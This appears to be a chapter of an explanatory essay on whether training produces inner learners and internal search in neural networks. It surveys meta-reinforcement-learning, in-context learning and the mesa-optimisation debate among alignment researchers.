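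The simplest test is the bandit problem. A player has a fixed number of pulls across several slot machines, each with its own unknown probability of paying out. Trying every machine often enough to be sure of the best one wastes pulls, but settling too early may mean playing a poor machine to the end. Mathematicians have worked out good strategies, including Thompson sampling, UCB and the Gittins index, which is optimal in some versions of the problem.

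Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 games, each with two slot machines, 100 pulls and new payout probabilities. At each pull the network received its last choice, the resulting reward and the pull number. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It lost less reward through bad choices than Thompson sampling or UCB, but more than the Gittins index. When they withheld the rewards from its input, it did no better than chance, so its success depended on what it learned during each game. These results are averages for the best five of 100 training settings, and a typical setting may have done worse.

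Duan and colleagues ran similar tests with more machines. Their scores are average total payouts over 1,000 games:

| Game | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

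The network fell behind in the longest and largest game. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and this network did as well as the index. The network could therefore implement a better procedure than reward-based training had found. Gradient descent can produce an inner learner, but not always the best one the weights could encode.

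The procedure a network learns can be very different from the one that trained it. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, one of ten machines always paid 5 and the other nine always paid 1. An eleventh paid at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which machine paid 5. With five pulls, trying the ten machines until the good one turns up earns about 11 on average, while pulling the eleventh first and then the good machine four times earns about 20.5. The trained network always pulled the eleventh first. In another experiment, the payout probabilities changed during the game, quickly in some games and slowly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results in the fast-changing games, although the payouts were its only evidence of the speed.

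A third experiment followed a 1949 study of monkeys by Harry Harlow. The network repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always earned a reward. The first choice had to be a guess. After that, a well-trained network always chose the rewarded picture, even though it had seen none of the test pictures in training. Only 43% of training runs with the best design and settings reached this level, so the outer loop was unreliable.

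### Whether these networks are optimisers

Wang and colleagues describe the result as a second reinforcement-learning algorithm that runs inside the network. In a LessWrong discussion of this work, Shah found it unsurprising. He argued that a player who doesn't know which machine is best has to look at the payouts to decide what to do, just as DQN has to look at the ball to play Pong. He considered the bandit results almost no evidence that trained networks contain search. But he could not imagine how deep reinforcement learning could produce an intelligent system that did not learn while running.

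Hubinger gave a general reason to expect such learning. The outer process can adjust the weights only after the network has acted, so if acting well depends on something the network must find out first, the network has to find it out itself. Another participant replied that an outer process could in principle update the weights after every step, and asked the others to stop using "learning" for such different things. The two came closer to agreeing when Hubinger gave the example of predicting text, where a model has to work out what the writer is trying to do from the words so far.

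Shah is right about search, but the comparison with Pong understates what the network does. In Pong the ball's position is on the screen, whereas the network has to estimate a slot machine's quality from dozens of payouts, which is learning by the definition in the first section. This learning can be simple, though. With two machines whose payout probabilities stay the same, a player needs only four running totals (the wins and losses on each machine) and a good rule for choosing based on them. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) supports the view that the inner loop is inference. The claim in its title is that such training yields agents that combine their prior with the evidence optimally.

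In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network behaved in a way that looks like planning. The player chooses between two doors. The left door leads to the left room three times out of four and otherwise to the right room, and the right door does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes from game to game. If the player takes the right door, ends up in the left room and gets a reward, a simple learner that repeats whatever earned a reward will take the right door again. A player who thinks ahead will switch to the left door, since it usually leads to the room that just gave the reward. The network switched, although Wang and colleagues had trained it with a model-free algorithm.

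Neuroscientists usually interpret this pattern as a sign of planning, but Wang and colleagues warned that other interpretations are possible. The doors worked the same way in every game, so training could have stored the rule "after a reward in the left room, take the left door" in the weights. A network with this rule would make the same choices without looking ahead.

In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain also learns in two loops. On this theory, the chemical dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, until activity there becomes a faster learning system of its own. The review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience* connects the theory to evidence that the area tracks past actions, their rewards and the expected value of new actions. If the theory is right, Shah has a precedent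 besides evolution, one in which the outer process works within a single lifetime. But the prefrontal cortex might track this information for another part of the brain to learn from.

### A few minutes of practice, after centuries of training

Slot machines require too little knowledge of the world to show whether the method works on richer tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team tested it on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand, which it sees as first-person images. Each of the more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks has a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. Some or all of the rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object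 it needs.

The team trained AdA as follows:

1. It generated a pool of 25 billion tasks.
2. From this pool, an automatic curriculum kept choosing tasks that AdA could not yet do well but could learn from.
3. AdA attempted each task up to six times in a row. An attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returned to its starting state but AdA kept its memory.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase AdA's rewards. The process ran for 100 billion steps.

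AdA uses a transformer, which can read a stored record of recent experience instead of compressing everything into a running memory. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt in the same environment, but one that could also read stored activations did nearly as well as the transformer.

The team then fixed the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 tasks outside the training pool. On over 80% of them, AdA did better on its final attempt when it was given more attempts. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than it was ever given in training. In one hand-designed task, it first tried different pairs of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it found the right pair, it collected the objects more directly each time. By the eighth attempt, it did almost as well as a version whose weights had been trained further on the test tasks.

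On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over the first few attempts at least as fast as human players. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA failed some tasks that people could do, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that almost never comes up in XLand. People failed others, probably because the controls were too difficult.

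AdA is the clearest example so far of a single system that acquires general knowledge once and then learns each task quickly. Thirteen attempts at a task take less than nine minutes, so t, in the notation of the first section, is a few minutes. W is the general training, which took 100 billion steps. AdA receives 7.5 images a second, so if each step is one image, W is more than 400 years of play. This much experience was available because XLand is a simulation that generates its own tasks. Nobody could collect centuries of varied experience for most of the jobs in the previous section, at least not without a realistic simulation of them.

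The team describes AdA's early attempts as hypothesis-driven exploration. This fairly describes the behaviour, but a stored habit of trying every untested pair and then repeating whatever worked would look much the same. The tests measured AdA's scores, not whether it compares plans before acting.

### How attention can take a step of gradient descent

Researchers can more easily find out what an inner learner computes when the network is tiny and the task is simple. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied linear regression, in which a learner has to find the weight that turns each input into its output. They showed that one layer of a transformer can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its input without changing its own weights.

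Take two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The rule is to double the input, so the correct answer for an input of 3 is 6. An ordinary program could start with a weight w of 0 and use half the sum of the squared errors as its measure of error:

L(w) = ½[(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

The slope of this error is 5w − 10, which is −10 when w is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes w from 0 to 1.0, and the prediction for 3 becomes 3.0.

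The part of a transformer that can do the same is attention. To process a new item, an attention layer calculates how relevant each earlier item is, then adds up information from the earlier items in proportion. In linear attention, a simplified form, the relevance can be just the product of the two inputs. For the new input 3, the relevance of the first example is 1 × 3 and that of the second is 2 × 3. The layer multiplies each relevance by that example's output, adds the results and scales the total by 0.1:

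0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0

The two answers agree because both methods do the same calculation in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and outputs to get a weight, 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1.0, and then multiplies this weight by 3. Attention multiplies by 3 first and then adds.

One step gets only halfway to 6. To allow another, the layer also has to subtract from each example's output the part that the current weight already explains. This leaves outputs of 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. A second layer can repeat the calculation on these outputs, which adds 0.1 × [1 × 3 + 2 × 6] = 1.5 to the prediction.

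| Layers, or steps | Equivalent weight | Prediction for 3 | Unexplained part of the two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 5.25 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.625 | 0.125 and 0.25 |

The error halves with each step. With a learning rate of 0.2, a single step would have reached the right answer. The outer loop can find a learning rate that works well on average across the training tasks and store it in the weights.

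Attention can do this, but training won't necessarily make it do so. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks, each with ten examples whose inputs were lists of ten numbers. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. Its weights also matched those the researchers had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention can't do better than one such step.

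Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent, and their predictions closely matched those of a variant that also adjusts the inputs at each step to reach the answer sooner. Training had therefore produced a better learning procedure than plain gradient descent, at least for this family of tasks.

Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers. The name fits Hubinger and colleagues' view that every learning algorithm is a search, but the single layer only multiplies and adds, and chooses no plan of action. If this is a learned optimiser, a network can be one without doing anything most people would recognise as deliberation.

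### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models works in a similar way, and other researchers have claimed that GPT models implicitly perform gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, both from 2023, are part of the resulting dispute over models trained on real text.

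There are several reasons for doubt. Language models use softmax attention, which rescales the relevance scores so that they add up to one. When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with this kind of attention, the networks matched gradient descent less well. The simple calculation above also needs each input and its output in one token, but in ordinary text they arrive one after the other. A two-layer network learned to copy them into one token first, but it took about ten times as long to train and managed only a single step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain a limited part of a complex process. Theorists are still extending the account. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, argues that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a related form of gradient descent.

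The examples in a prompt often contain far too little information to learn from. If someone gives a model three English words with their French translations and then the word "cheese", no learning algorithm could work out *fromage* from the three pairs. The model must already know French, and the examples only show it that the task is translation. Some in-context learning therefore consists of recognising a known task, which is much closer to looking something up than to training a small model inside a large one.

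### Choosing among known tasks or solving new ones

The difference between recognising a task and learning it matters a great deal for Shah's argument, because a system that can only recognise tasks from its training would be no use for the rare and changing work described in the previous section. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a way to distinguish recognition from learning and to see when training produces each.

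In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on linear regression with noisy outputs, but drew every training example from a limited set of tasks. They then compared the networks with two ideal methods. The memorising method assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks and averages the weights of those tasks, giving more influence to those that fit the examples better. The general method, ridge regression, assumes only that the weights are probably not very large, and calculates the best estimate from the examples.

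The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show how far apart the two can be. Suppose training had included just two tasks, with weights of 1 and 4. A weight of 1 fits the pairs badly, with a total squared error of 5, but a weight of 4 fits much worse, with 20. At the noise level in the study, the memorising method would be practically certain that the weight is 1 and would predict 3 for an input of 3. More examples would only make it more certain. The general method gives

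w = (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 1.9

where 0.25 is the noise. Its prediction is 5.7, and more examples would bring it closer to 6.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorising method, doing very well on tasks they had seen and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like the general method. The effect of further training reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below this threshold, more training on the same tasks made a network more like the memorising method. Above it, more training made the network more like the general method, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

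This happened even though memorising would still have given a lower error on the training tasks. The networks also did better than a version of the memorising method that allows for blurring between remembered tasks, so they had not simply blurred the tasks they remembered. The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complex. It only doubled each time Raventós and colleagues doubled the number of weights in each task, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

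Of the experiments on learned learning procedures, this one comes closest to testing Shah's conclusion. The researchers gave the network no learning algorithm for new tasks and no direct reward for having one. Ordinary training still produced one once the tasks were varied enough. This fits Shah's expectation that general AI would come from training on a huge variety of tasks. It may also explain why the cellular automata in the third section were useful, since every sequence followed a different rule. AdA showed the same pattern, with agents trained on 25 billion tasks adapting better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million.

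### Why the general method can come first and then disappear

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why a network would learn the general method when memorising scores better in training. They studied regression, a classification task and a game of guessing which balls will come out of an urn. Their explanation weighs accuracy against simplicity. The memorising method has to store every training task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the general method stays the same size. They express a network's preference for memorising as

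η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising method's error is on the training tasks. ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity, estimated by compressing the code and data that each method requires. The constants α and γ describe how quickly the evidence from training builds up. At η = 0 the network weights the two methods' predictions equally, and at η = 2 it gives the memorising method a weight of 88%.

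Early in training N is small, so the penalty on memorising dominates and the network tends to use the general method. As training continues, memorising gains a larger advantage in accuracy and can take over. A network may therefore learn to solve new tasks and later lose the ability. More varied tasks increase the penalty, and the time until the network switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs very accurately throughout training, and the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in regression.

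Raventós and colleagues found that more training on highly varied tasks brings a network ever closer to the general method, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with such varied tasks. In practice, the drift may take longer than any training run, and their formula allows the general method to last indefinitely if the tasks are so numerous that both methods give nearly the same answers. But if Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a developer could lose an inner learner by training for too long on too few tasks.

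Making a network larger can also make it less likely to learn the general method. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider layers memorised more, apparently because the complexity penalty was smaller for them. Raventós and colleagues found that enlarging a small network raised the number of tasks it needed to learn the general method. A larger model therefore needs more varied training to become a general learner.

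These findings are hard to apply to language models because nobody knows how to divide a collection of web pages into tasks and count them. The models do see most of their text only a few times, which should favour the general method, and the text is enormously varied. Raventós and colleagues leave open how far their result applies to language, though they think it may mean that models can solve many language tasks quite unlike their training text.

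### How far a learned procedure reaches

Even the general method in these experiments is general only within a narrow family of tasks. The new regression tasks had new weights, but they were still linear, with inputs of the same size and noise of the same strength. A network that can solve all of them may be unable to fit a curve.

Small changes can cause trouble. Suppose all the numbers in the worked example double, so that the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8). The right weight is still 2, but with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step now takes the weight from 0 to 4, the second takes it back to 0, and it keeps alternating between the two. Von Oswald and colleagues saw a similar effect in their layer, which they trained on inputs between −1 and 1. Its errors rose quickly when they tested it on larger inputs. Gradient descent with the same fixed learning rate failed in the same way, but a programmer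 can choose a new rate for a new problem, whereas the trained layer's rate is fixed in its weights.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in their bandit players. Some networks trained only on pairs of machines where one was good exactly to the extent that the other was bad, so every pull gave information about both. These networks learned to exploit the connection and did about as well as the Gittins index. On machines with no such connection, they did worse than networks trained on independent machines, because their prior still included the connection. However, networks trained on pairs with a clear difference between the machines did generalise well to pairs that were harder to tell apart.

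An inner learner is fast partly because it is narrow. Gradient descent can train a network for almost anything because it assumes little about the task, and it is slow for the same reason. An inner learner has built-in assumptions about its tasks, and it saves data to the extent that those assumptions are true. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gave the example of a network that OpenAI trained to control a robot hand. The network adapts to an unfamiliar hand far faster than its training algorithm could, but it cannot play the video game Dota 2, which the same training algorithm can also learn.

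For a general AI, the family of tasks would have to include most of what people do. AdA's 10⁴⁰ tasks suggest that a family can be very large, but AdA's failure with the tool shows that even a very large family can cover too little. All those tasks combine the same kinds of goals, objects and rules, and a situation that rarely arises among them remains hard however many tasks there are. It is an open question whether training on text, code and simulated work covers enough of the situations that matter, and the experiments on regression and slot machines are too small to answer it.

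These results make the learning part of Shah's conclusion credible. Gradient descent can produce a system that learns new tasks from a few examples or a few minutes of practice, and training on varied tasks can favour such a system over one that stores an answer for each. But this kind of inner learner may have very little in common with the optimisers that worry safety researchers. The regression networks take in examples and return a number, so they have no actions to plan and no outcome to bring about beyond the prediction. The bandit players and AdA do act, and they reliably end up with more reward, but a running estimate of what works and a stored rule for acting on it could explain that just as well as a search through possible plans.

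## Does training favour search over stored rules?

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent compares plans or follows stored rules, so researchers have tried to work out from how training works which of the two gradient descent is more likely to produce. Shah's example of noughts and crosses helps because the game is small enough to count what each option requires. In his Alignment Newsletter version, a search over programs first finds heuristics, such as taking the centre or completing a row of three. Eventually it may find minimax, a procedure that itself searches for the best move.

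### Three ways to play noughts and crosses

Minimax plays out every possible continuation to the end and scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose the opponent has opened in a corner. Minimax finds that seven of the eight replies let the opponent force a win and that the centre leads to a draw, so it plays the centre.

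A player with the rule "take the centre if it is free" makes the same move without looking ahead. A player can avoid ever losing by trying eight such rules in order: win if possible, block a win, make two threats at once, stop the opponent from doing so, take the centre, take the corner opposite the opponent's, take any corner, take any side square.

A table of answers can play noughts and crosses without any rules. Each of the nine squares can hold a nought, a cross or nothing, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and four bits are enough to record a move for each. Most entries are never used, because a player has to choose a move in only 4,520 of these arrangements.

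| Method | Length | Work to choose the opening move |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rules | Roughly 600 characters of program | At most a few hundred checks |
| Table of all positions | About 9,800 bytes | One look-up |
| Minimax | About 250 characters of program | 549,946 positions examined |

The program lengths are for compact Python code, and the one for the rules is a rough estimate. Minimax is the shortest program and by far the slowest. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a programming page at Stanford, speeds it up with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it is clearly worse than another. A program can also save time by storing the scores of positions it has already evaluated, since only 5,478 different positions can arise.

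On a larger board, where a player needs a full row of four or five, the costs change:

| Board | Table of all positions | Possible orders of filling the board |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9.8 kilobytes | 362,880 |
| 4 × 4 | 22 megabytes | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 5 × 5 | 530 gigabytes | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

As the game grows, the minimax program stays almost the same length, but running it to the end soon becomes impossible. The web essay *BetaZero* points out that in principle it would play chess and Go perfectly too. In practice, a program for a big game can search only some way ahead and must use stored knowledge to judge the positions it reaches. Larger games therefore rule out both the complete table and the complete search, and favour a mixture of search and stored rules.

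*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* uses noughts and crosses to make the opposite point from Shah's. Simple rules already play the game perfectly, so training need not produce a program that searches. If training rewards only results, minimax is no improvement on the eight rules, but if it also favours shorter programs, minimax is better.

### When search pays for itself

Hubinger and colleagues expect varied environments to favour search, and they use a small model to explain why. They measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the remaining options, like a hand in the card game of the first section. Outer training supplies P bits in total. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each requires a completely different response. Training has to divide the bits it spends on stored responses among all N, while a learned search can apply all of its x bits to the situation in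 front of it. Building the search takes f(x) of training's bits. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, compared with P/N if there is no search. Search is better when x is greater than f(x)/N, which means when N is greater than f(x)/x. With invented figures, if it takes 400 bits to build a search worth 10 bits, search pays once there are more than 40 kinds of situation. If P is 1,000 and N is 10, stored responses give each situation 100 bits and search gives 70. If N is 100, the figures are 10 and 16.

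The comparison no longer depends on P, so in this model extra training never makes stored responses the better choice. Yet Hubinger and colleagues also say that heuristics have the advantage when developers spend far more computing on training a model than on running it. Two limits that the formula leaves out can reconcile these claims. First, choosing among nine squares takes at most 3.2 bits, so search adds nothing once training can supply that much for every position. Second, a network that does little computing for each answer can reach only a small x.

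The assumption that every situation needs a different response is harder to defend. One commenter observed that GPT-2, an early language model, handled many tasks with a single way of predicting text. Similarly, in Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiment, what the network learned from English also helped it with code. When situations have a lot in common, the network doesn't need separate training for each, and stored knowledge is useful in many more situations than the model implies.

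In another exchange under the chapter, one participant thought that heuristics could achieve any level of performance, given a large enough network. Another replied with a game in which two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of text. After each turn, the string goes through SHA-256, a function that scrambles text so thoroughly that its output looks random. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins, so no rule of thumb can help a player choose the better letter.

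Even so, a player doesn't need to search if the game always starts from an empty string. Only 1,023 positions with a choice can then arise, and a table with one bit for each fits into 128 bytes. The same commenter suggested a one-player variation with a random starting string. That player has only 1,024 sequences of letters to try, but there are far too many possible starting strings to store in a table. The player has to search because the starting strings vary without any usable pattern. The participant who had defended heuristics accepted the counterexample and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

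Hubinger and colleagues' other main argument is that a search program can take less space to store than a list of rules. Suppose a maze has 10,000 junctions with two ways on from each. A list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, while a program that finds a way through any maze can be a few hundred bytes long. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it may produce the search program even though it has only ever used this one maze. A network with limited capacity faces this kind of pressure because it has to fit as much good behaviour as it can into a fixed number of weights.

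A penalty on running time instead favours answers worked out in advance over search. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a task could never be a learned optimiser. They were also unsure whether gradient descent could reach a search procedure, because it improves a network in small steps and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance.

### The case for heuristics

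In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov disputes the compression argument. He defines search as evaluating multiple candidates and returning the best. Programmers prefer short programs, he says, because their own time is worth more than the computer's, and short programs often search. Gradient descent instead adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are already fixed. His example network has 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Such a network gains nothing from a shorter description, and any computation it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better rule.

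Minimax would barely fit in that network. A noughts-and-crosses board takes two bytes, so examining all 549,946 positions in parallel would need about a megabyte. Merging repeated positions would reduce this to 11 kilobytes, which does fit. But the full table of answers is no larger and gives the move immediately.

Vendrov argues that gradient descent favours networks with small weights, which is different from favouring short programs. One commenter countered that more weight settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so training is more likely to find simple behaviour. Vendrov replied elsewhere that if this effect were strong, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. In practice, he said, models shrink to about half their size before they get much worse. Another participant answered that the effect is already large if half of a network's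 possible adjustments make no difference.

The work on in-context learning offers some evidence for both sides. The complexity penalty in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula suggests that training does favour short programs to some extent. But the penalty seemed to be smaller for wider networks, and leading models are far larger than any in that study. The compact method in the regression experiment also calculated its answer directly, without comparing candidates, so even when training favours a short, general procedure, that procedure need not be a search.

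Vendrov allowed that networks trained on random mazes might learn to search, because such mazes offer few shortcuts. He also allowed that evolution may have favoured compact procedures more than gradient descent does, because a small genome had to specify the brain. He limited his claim to search and left open whether training produces systems that steer towards a goal in other ways, as a thermostat does by comparing the temperature with its setting.

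### Search that doesn't try everything

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov had in mind an inefficient kind of search. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones is only one way to do this, and people seldom use it.

A busy person planning a trip to the grocery shop first looks for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint. They then pick a shop near where they will be, and leave the exact route for later. Each decision rules out a huge number of plans that the person never considers individually. A long drive from Los Angeles to Seattle likewise splits into shorter ones, such as Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same method can plan each stage.

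Efficient search needs heuristics, but Wentworth argues that there are general methods for making them, so a system need not store a separate set for every task. One method is to ignore some constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which openings to try first. The path-finding algorithm A* adds this estimate to the distance already travelled and always continues from the place with the lowest total.

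A heuristic can greatly reduce the search. On an open grid with the goal ten squares to the east, a program that explores evenly in all directions may examine all 221 squares within ten steps. A* examines only the 11 squares on the direct line, counting both ends. Walls would make it examine more, but usually still far fewer than blind exploration. Straight-line distance helps in reaching any exit, so one heuristic can serve many goals in the same surroundings. Wentworth concludes that training on varied problems should favour a few reusable parts over a long list of special rules, and that a search which can call itself on subproblems is a particularly economical part.

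Vendrov wrote that the argument had moved him substantially towards expecting something like A* inside trained networks, despite the extra computation, and he added it to the caveats in his post. But he accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly, and not for transformers, which have a fixed number of layers for each token. He still rejected the compression argument for networks trained with current methods.

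Part of the disagreement was about what counts as "search". Vendrov estimated that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when they solve a problem, whereas A* may evaluate millions, so he wouldn't call human problem-solving very search-like. He also objected that Wentworth's definition would include the standard step-by-step method for solving simultaneous equations, which never considers a wrong answer. Wentworth replied that a method has to work on a wide range of problems to count as search. The shopper, at least, compares alternatives, one decision at a time. If those comparisons follow an explicit objective, the shopper is performing internal search as Hubinger and colleagues describe it.

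Wentworth's reply shows that internal search could take little enough computation for training to favour it, but not that gradient descent can build the necessary parts in small steps that each improve the network.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge proposed a clearer vocabulary in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at an AI safety company. A direct optimiser works out the best answer when it meets a problem. An amortised optimiser learns in advance how to get from problems to answers, then applies what it learned. One commenter wrote the difference in symbols, roughly as follows:

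Direct: y = the candidate with the lowest L(x, y)

Amortised: y = f(x; φ)

Here x is the problem, y is the answer and L measures how bad an answer is. Training chose the network's weights, φ, to make L low on average. The direct method searches over answers for each problem, whereas the amortised method searches only once, over weights, during training.

Amortising search can take little extra computation, as in noughts and crosses. A full run of minimax from the empty board visits every position that can arise, so a program that records the best move for each position as it goes has a complete table before it makes its first move. In a large game, the program can't visit every position, so it has to learn from a sample and generalise, with no guarantee of good moves in positions unlike those in the sample.

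Most successful planning systems combine search with stored rules, as EfficientZero V2 does when it trains one network to imitate the results of its own searches. Millidge thinks people combine them too, acting mostly out of habit and planning when a task is new and important. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* suggests that neural networks may contain heuristics that approximate parts of a search without running a clean search procedure. Similarly, a chess player's quick judgement owes much to years of careful analysis but doesn't involve analysing the moves.

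Millidge classified language models as amortised optimisers because each pass through the network turns the text so far directly into a prediction. He was unsure, but thought the fixed length of a pass would make it hard for a powerful search to develop inside it. One commenter replied that nobody knows what structure a search requires, and that a network without loops might still contain a search.

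A language model can get around the limit by writing an intermediate step into its text, reading it back in the next pass and continuing from there. Millidge regards such written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. A model that writes out two plans, compares them and chooses one is doing run-time search, even if no single pass through the network compares anything. Shah could therefore plausibly be right about the system as a whole while Vendrov is right about the network inside it.

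### Competent agents and world models

One can try to avoid guessing what gradient descent prefers by asking what any sufficiently capable agent must contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind in *General agents need world models*. It assumes the following:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The rules don't change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
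- The agent accepts goals made up of as many as n steps, with n greater than 1, including goals that give it a choice between two such sequences.
- For every one of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that anyone who knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in each situation for each goal, can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

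|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof extracts this knowledge through bets. For example, a robot on an icy floor might have an action "right" that moves it to the next tile with unknown probability P.

1. Give the robot a goal with two options. It can press button A and then, in N attempts at moving right from the same tile, succeed at most k times. Or it can press button B and then succeed more than k times.
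2. See which button it presses. A perfect robot presses the one with the better chance.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to N, and let k* be the lowest k for which it presses A. For a perfect robot, k* is the median number of successes, which is close to NP, so k*/N is a good estimate of P.
4. Allow for mistakes. If the option it chooses has probability q, the other has 1 − q, so q must be at least (1 − δ)(1 − q). A standard inequality about how far random counts stray from their average then puts k* within √[NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)] of NP.
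5. Divide by N. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (get to the tile and move, then check the result), and the button adds one, so n = 2N + 1. Substituting this gives the formula.

If P is 0.7 and N is 100, a perfect robot's choices reveal P to within 0.046. A robot whose chance of success may be as low as half the best possible still reveals P to within 0.065. As the goals become longer, an agent that still does well on them must reflect the environment's probabilities more accurately. The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues show that such agents need no comparable knowledge of the environment.

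The result supports the first half of Shah's picture, that a general system has to know how the world works, but it does not establish that the agent searches. Suppose someone used a huge computer to work out the best action for every goal and every possible history, then stored the answers in a table. An agent that looked up its actions in this table would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the bets would reveal the same probabilities, but it would never predict the result of an action or compare two plans. The theorem depends only on the agent's choices, so it can't show whether an agent plans or looks up its actions.

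Such a table would be impractically large, because the number of possible goals grows exponentially with their length. A real agent would need something more compact, and a world model combined with a planner is an obvious candidate. But that conclusion depends on the compression argument and shares its difficulties, and the theorem adds no new reason to accept it. The theorem also applies only to agents that perform near-optimally on every goal in a very broad class, and few real systems come close to that.

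### Where sample inefficiency matters

Millidge argues that amortised methods must eventually be less sample-efficient than direct ones. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that learns moves from examples would have to see millions of games. But this comparison gives the searching program the rules from the start. On Atari, agents have to learn what their actions do, and with the same amount of play, BBF, which does not plan ahead, learned nearly as well as EfficientZero V2, which does. So searching does not always have this advantage, even when computing power is plentiful.

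Search requires knowing which options are available, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. A system with this knowledge can search instead of learning from examples. A player who knows the rules of noughts and crosses can play perfectly by minimax without having seen a game. But search can't supply missing knowledge of what the options would lead to. A company's purchasing system may compare a thousand delivery plans and still choose badly because it hasn't learned that a supplier has become unreliable. It needs an inner learner to learn this from one or two late deliveries.

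Sample inefficiency therefore only partly strengthens the argument from variety. When training has few examples of each situation, it can't store a good response for each, so the system has to compute more of its response when it meets the task. It could do this by search if the consequences of its actions are known. It could also learn from the input, as the regression networks do, or simply apply shared knowledge from pretraining.

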